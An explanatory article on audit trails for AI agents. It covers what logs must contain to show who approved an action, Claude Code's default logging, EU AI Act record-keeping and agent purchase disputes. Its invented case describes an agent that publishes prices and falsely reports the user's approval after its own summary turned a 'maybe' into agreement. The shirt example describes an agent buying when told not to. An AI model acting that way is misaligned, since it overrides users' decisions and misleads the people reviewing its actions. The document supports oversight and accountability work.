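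Looking up the message for each action takes time, and it is possible only if somebody has kept the full transcript. If nobody can find the message, the reviewer has to ask the user again, even if the user already gave permission.

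## Keeping a record that shows who said what

A full transcript lets a reviewer find the message that seems to give permission, but it doesn't always show who or what wrote it. Identifying the writer requires an audit trail, a record that lets a third party reconstruct who said, decided and did what.

### What the record has to contain

| Item | Dispute it settles |
|---|---|
| The exact input behind each reply | Did the model have the user's instruction when it acted? |
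| The role label on each message | Did the software present the text to the model as the user's? |
| The process that produced each message, such as a keyboard, a model or a script | Did a person write the "yes"? |
| The version of each document | Was the notice period 30 days in the copy the model read, or did somebody change it later? |
| Tool results | Did a search return the figure, or did the model make it up? |
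| The text before and after compaction | Did the user choose the database, or did a summary turn "maybe" into a choice? |
| Approvals, with the exact action, the person and the time | Who allowed this action, and did they do so before it happened? |
| Protection against later edits | Has anyone changed the record since? |

Protection against edits usually relies on hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and it changes if even one letter of the text changes. If each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, an edited entry 40 will no longer match the hash in entry 41. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate all the later hashes, so the organisation should regularly send the latest hash to an outsider. These checks expose later edits but not entries that were false from the start, such as a script's message that the software logged as typed by the user.

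### What a role label proves

A role label shows which channel a text came through, but not whether a person wrote it, because harnesses also put tool results and their own notices in user messages.

Software can also change what a user said before the model reads it. Hooks are scripts that run automatically at set points in a session. Since November 2026, hooks in cloud sessions of Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can no longer replace the user's answer to a question from Claude, which implies that they previously could (Anthropic, 2026).

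To show that a person wrote a message, the log must also record the keyboard input and the signed-in account. Even these records don't prove who was at the keyboard or whether that person pasted someone else's text. Shared accounts make identification harder. When people call Claude in a shared Slack channel, it works under the organisation's identity, and Anthropic's *Monitoring usage* warns administrators not to rely on the log's user fields to find out who called it.

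### Why the model's own account is not a record

A model asked "Who approved this?" writes a new answer from its current input. If a summary has replaced the original messages, the model can only use the summary, and it may misattribute messages even when the originals are still in its input.

Bensen points out that when a model alters a statement, nothing marks the new version as a revision. Only the raw transcript contains both versions, and people rarely check it. The model's account still belongs in the log as evidence of what the model told the user, but it shouldn't be treated as evidence of what happened.

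### Reconstructing a disputed deployment

In this invented session, Maya, who runs an online shop, is working with a coding agent. New prices go online at 14:31, and Maya says she never approved this. The chat window shows ten messages:

| No. | Time | Shown as | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13:02 | Maya | Asks for new prices on the site, following an attached list |
| 2 | 13:09 | Agent | Reports that the prices are ready in a draft |
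| 3 | 13:11 | Maya | Asks for a test of the checkout page |
| 4 | 13:13 | Agent | Starts the test and suggests publishing the draft if it passes |
| 5 | 13:14 | Maya | Answers "maybe" and wants a colleague to check the list first |
| 6 | 13:15 | Agent | Offers to shorten the product descriptions in the meantime |
| 7 | 13:17 | Maya | Accepts the offer |
| 8 | 13:58 | Agent | Reports that the descriptions are done |
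| 9 | 14:30 | Maya | Says that the test has passed and to carry on as agreed |
| 10 | 14:31 | Agent | Reports that the new prices are online, as Maya approved |

Going by the chat window, Maya probably did approve. Message 9 appears under her name, and her colleague could have checked the list by then. The full log gives a different picture:

| Entry | Role label | Produced by | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
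| Messages 1, 3, 5 and 7 | user | Keyboard, Maya's account | Includes a copy of the price list as she attached it |
| Messages 2, 4, 6 and 8 | assistant | Model | Includes the exact input for each reply |
| Compaction, 14:05 | user | Model | Replaces messages 1 to 8 with a summary, which includes "User agreed to publish once the test passes" |
| Message 9, 14:30 | user | Notification script | Ran when the test finished |
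| Permission check, 14:31 | none | Saved rule | Lets the agent publish without asking; Maya created the rule on 2 November |
| Result of the publishing command, 14:31 | tool | Publishing program | Confirms that the draft is online |
| Message 10, 14:31 | assistant | Model | Input: the operator's instructions, the summary, message 9, and the publishing command with its result |

A reviewer can trace the approval backwards from the deployment:

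1. Nobody pressed a button at 14:31. A saved rule let the command run, so any approval of this particular deployment must be in the conversation.
2. The model stated in message 10 that Maya had approved. The only parts of its input that could support this are the summary and message 9.
3. A script sent message 9, which contains no new approval and only refers to an earlier agreement.
4. That agreement appears only in the summary. The messages it replaced contain the model's suggestion and Maya's "maybe".

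The approval therefore began as the model's own suggestion. The summary wrongly recorded it as Maya's agreement, and the script's message prompted the model to act on it. Maya did not approve this deployment, though she had created a rule that let the agent publish without asking. The log is not enough to decide whether that makes her partly responsible.

Without the record of what produced message 9, a reviewer could not tell whether Maya sent it. The reviewer would have a message with the user label under her name, and her word that she didn't send it. If she did send it, "carry on as agreed" could well have meant publishing, since that was the only plan that depended on the test.

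Losing the text of the summary would matter less. The reviewer would still know that Maya had not approved the deployment, but not why the model treated it as approved.

### What Claude Code logs by default

Claude Code can export a log of its activity to an organisation's monitoring system. With the default content settings, that log would not settle Maya's case:

| What the reviewer needs | What the log contains by default |
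|---|---|
| The text of prompts and replies | Their length, with a placeholder instead of the text |
| Whether a person typed message 9 | A "user prompt" event, which Claude Code also logs for turns it starts itself |
| The summary | Approximate token counts before and after compaction |
| The exact input | Nothing |
| Who allowed the command | Whether a person, a hook or a setting decided, but not which setting |

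Administrators can also log the text of Claude's replies, without its reasoning or tool calls. A separate option logs the raw requests. If the requests go into the log itself, Claude Code truncates each one to 60 KB by default, or roughly 15,000 tokens of English, so most of a long conversation would be missing. Saving the requests as separate files avoids this truncation, but Claude Code still removes the model's earlier reasoning.

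Even the raw request would only show that message 9 had the user label. Claude Code separately measures how long people spend typing and reading, which might suggest that nobody was active at 14:30. But this measurement isn't linked to individual messages.

The permission record is more useful because it normally distinguishes a person's "yes" from a saved rule. However, Anthropic notes that in sessions without the interactive screen, the log also records later actions covered by an earlier "yes" as the user's choice. If Claude Code connects with an API key instead of a personal account, the log identifies only the installation and the session, not the person, unless the organisation adds names itself.

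Claude Code also keeps transcripts on the user's machine, but it deletes them after 30 days by default. Anyone who expects disputes after that would need to extend the period or keep copies elsewhere.

### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act includes logging duties for high-risk systems, but as of December 2026 they do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. The regulation left the text of the three main articles on logs unchanged:

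- Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime.
- Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop or market a system, to keep the logs they control for at least six months.
- Article 26 places the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system. A company that uses an agent hosted by someone else may control few of the logs.

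None of these articles explicitly requires a record of who first made a claim. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* requires logs to cover events relevant to identifying risks and major changes, monitoring the system after its release, and monitoring its operation. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act does not specify which data to record.

The logging rules require logs to identify people only for remote biometric identification systems, such as facial recognition in public places. These systems must log who verified the results, but this doesn't show who first suggested a match.

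Article 12 can arguably be read more broadly. A system that mistakes its own suggestions for human approval may well present a risk, so the source of each approval could count as relevant to identifying it. But this isn't in the article's text, and a provider could plausibly argue that a log of inputs, outputs and errors is enough.

Article 26 also requires deployers to assign competent people to oversee the system. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, advises that an organisation chart is not enough to prove this. It says the evidence should include a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. This evidence would help show who approved something, but not where the idea came from.

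Systems already on the market when the rules begin will be covered only if their design later changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission can also limit Articles 12 and 19 for some products if other EU safety law gives equal protection. Maya's agent would probably not be covered, because publishing prices for a shop is not normally a high-risk use.

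### Purchases nobody approved

Payments add another difficulty because several companies each hold part of the record. Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The agent's provider has the instruction, the retailer has the order and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing links the charge to the task.

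The retailer might have had no reason to refuse. Many services let an application act for a user if it presents an access token, a digital pass the user may have approved weeks earlier. The token can permit purchases in general even when today's instruction forbids one, much as Maya's saved rule let the agent publish.

The article proposes giving each task a reference number that appears in every company's records. The provider would also sign a statement of what the user allowed, which the user would approve before the agent started. The retailer would check this statement before accepting the order. In the shirt example, the statement would rule out a purchase, so the retailer would block the order. The provider would also keep the user's original request in case the statement was wrong.

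Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides part of this. It creates records of the limits a user approved and the information each party saw. One is the Cart Mandate, which the user signs to approve a specific purchase. In Google Cloud's example, a user wants teal shoes, but the agent shows blue ones. If the user signs for the blue shoes anyway, the merchant can prove that the user saw and approved them, and the user is responsible. The original request is still needed to show that the agent, not the user, chose blue.

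AP2 is less helpful when nobody signed anything. A missing mandate is good evidence that the user didn't approve a purchase, but only if the retailer requires a mandate for every purchase by an agent. If the retailer also accepts ordinary access tokens, an agent can place an order without a mandate. According to Stuff, AP2 also does not determine who bears the loss or how long each company must keep its records.

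The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would require certain agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It would not expressly require records that connect the agent's provider, the retailer and the payment service, so the dispute over the shirt could remain unresolved even if everyone complied.

### What a full record costs

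A full log contains everything people type or paste, including passwords and remarks about colleagues. Leaving the text out protects this information but also removes the evidence of what was said. One compromise is to log the time, the label and the producer of every message, and keep the full text only for sessions with consequential actions.

Another option is to log a hash of each message and leave the text with the user. If the user later produces the text, the hash shows whether it has changed. Short messages need extra protection, because anyone could calculate the hash of "yes" and look for a match. Adding a secret random value to each message before hashing it prevents this. For a similar reason, Claude Code leaves the hash of an organisation's settings out of its log by default.

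Storage grows quickly if the log keeps the exact input for every reply, because each input repeats the conversation so far. Suppose a session has 200 replies and each exchange adds 1,000 tokens:

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 20.1 million tokens

That is about 80 MB of text, compared with 0.8 MB for the conversation itself. The log can avoid most of this by storing each message once and, for each reply, a list of the messages in its input. It must also store any changes the harness made to those messages, or the exact input can't be reconstructed from the list.

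Reviewers' time is probably the larger burden. If a trace like Maya's takes 20 minutes, checking 300 deployments a week would take 100 hours. Software can reduce the number to check by flagging deployments where the log has no record of a person approving that exact action beforehand. It would have flagged Maya's, because the command ran under a saved rule rather than a person's approval.

### What the user already thought

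Even a perfect log doesn't record what happened before the conversation. The log of Maya's session shows that at 13:13 the agent was the first to suggest publishing the prices after the test. But Maya may have planned to do so before she opened the chat, and had no reason to mention it.

Asking Maya afterwards may not help, because people sometimes remember an AI's idea as their own. An email she sent to her colleague that morning could show that she already had the plan. Without such an email, the log still proves that the agent mentioned the plan first, but not that she got it from the agent.
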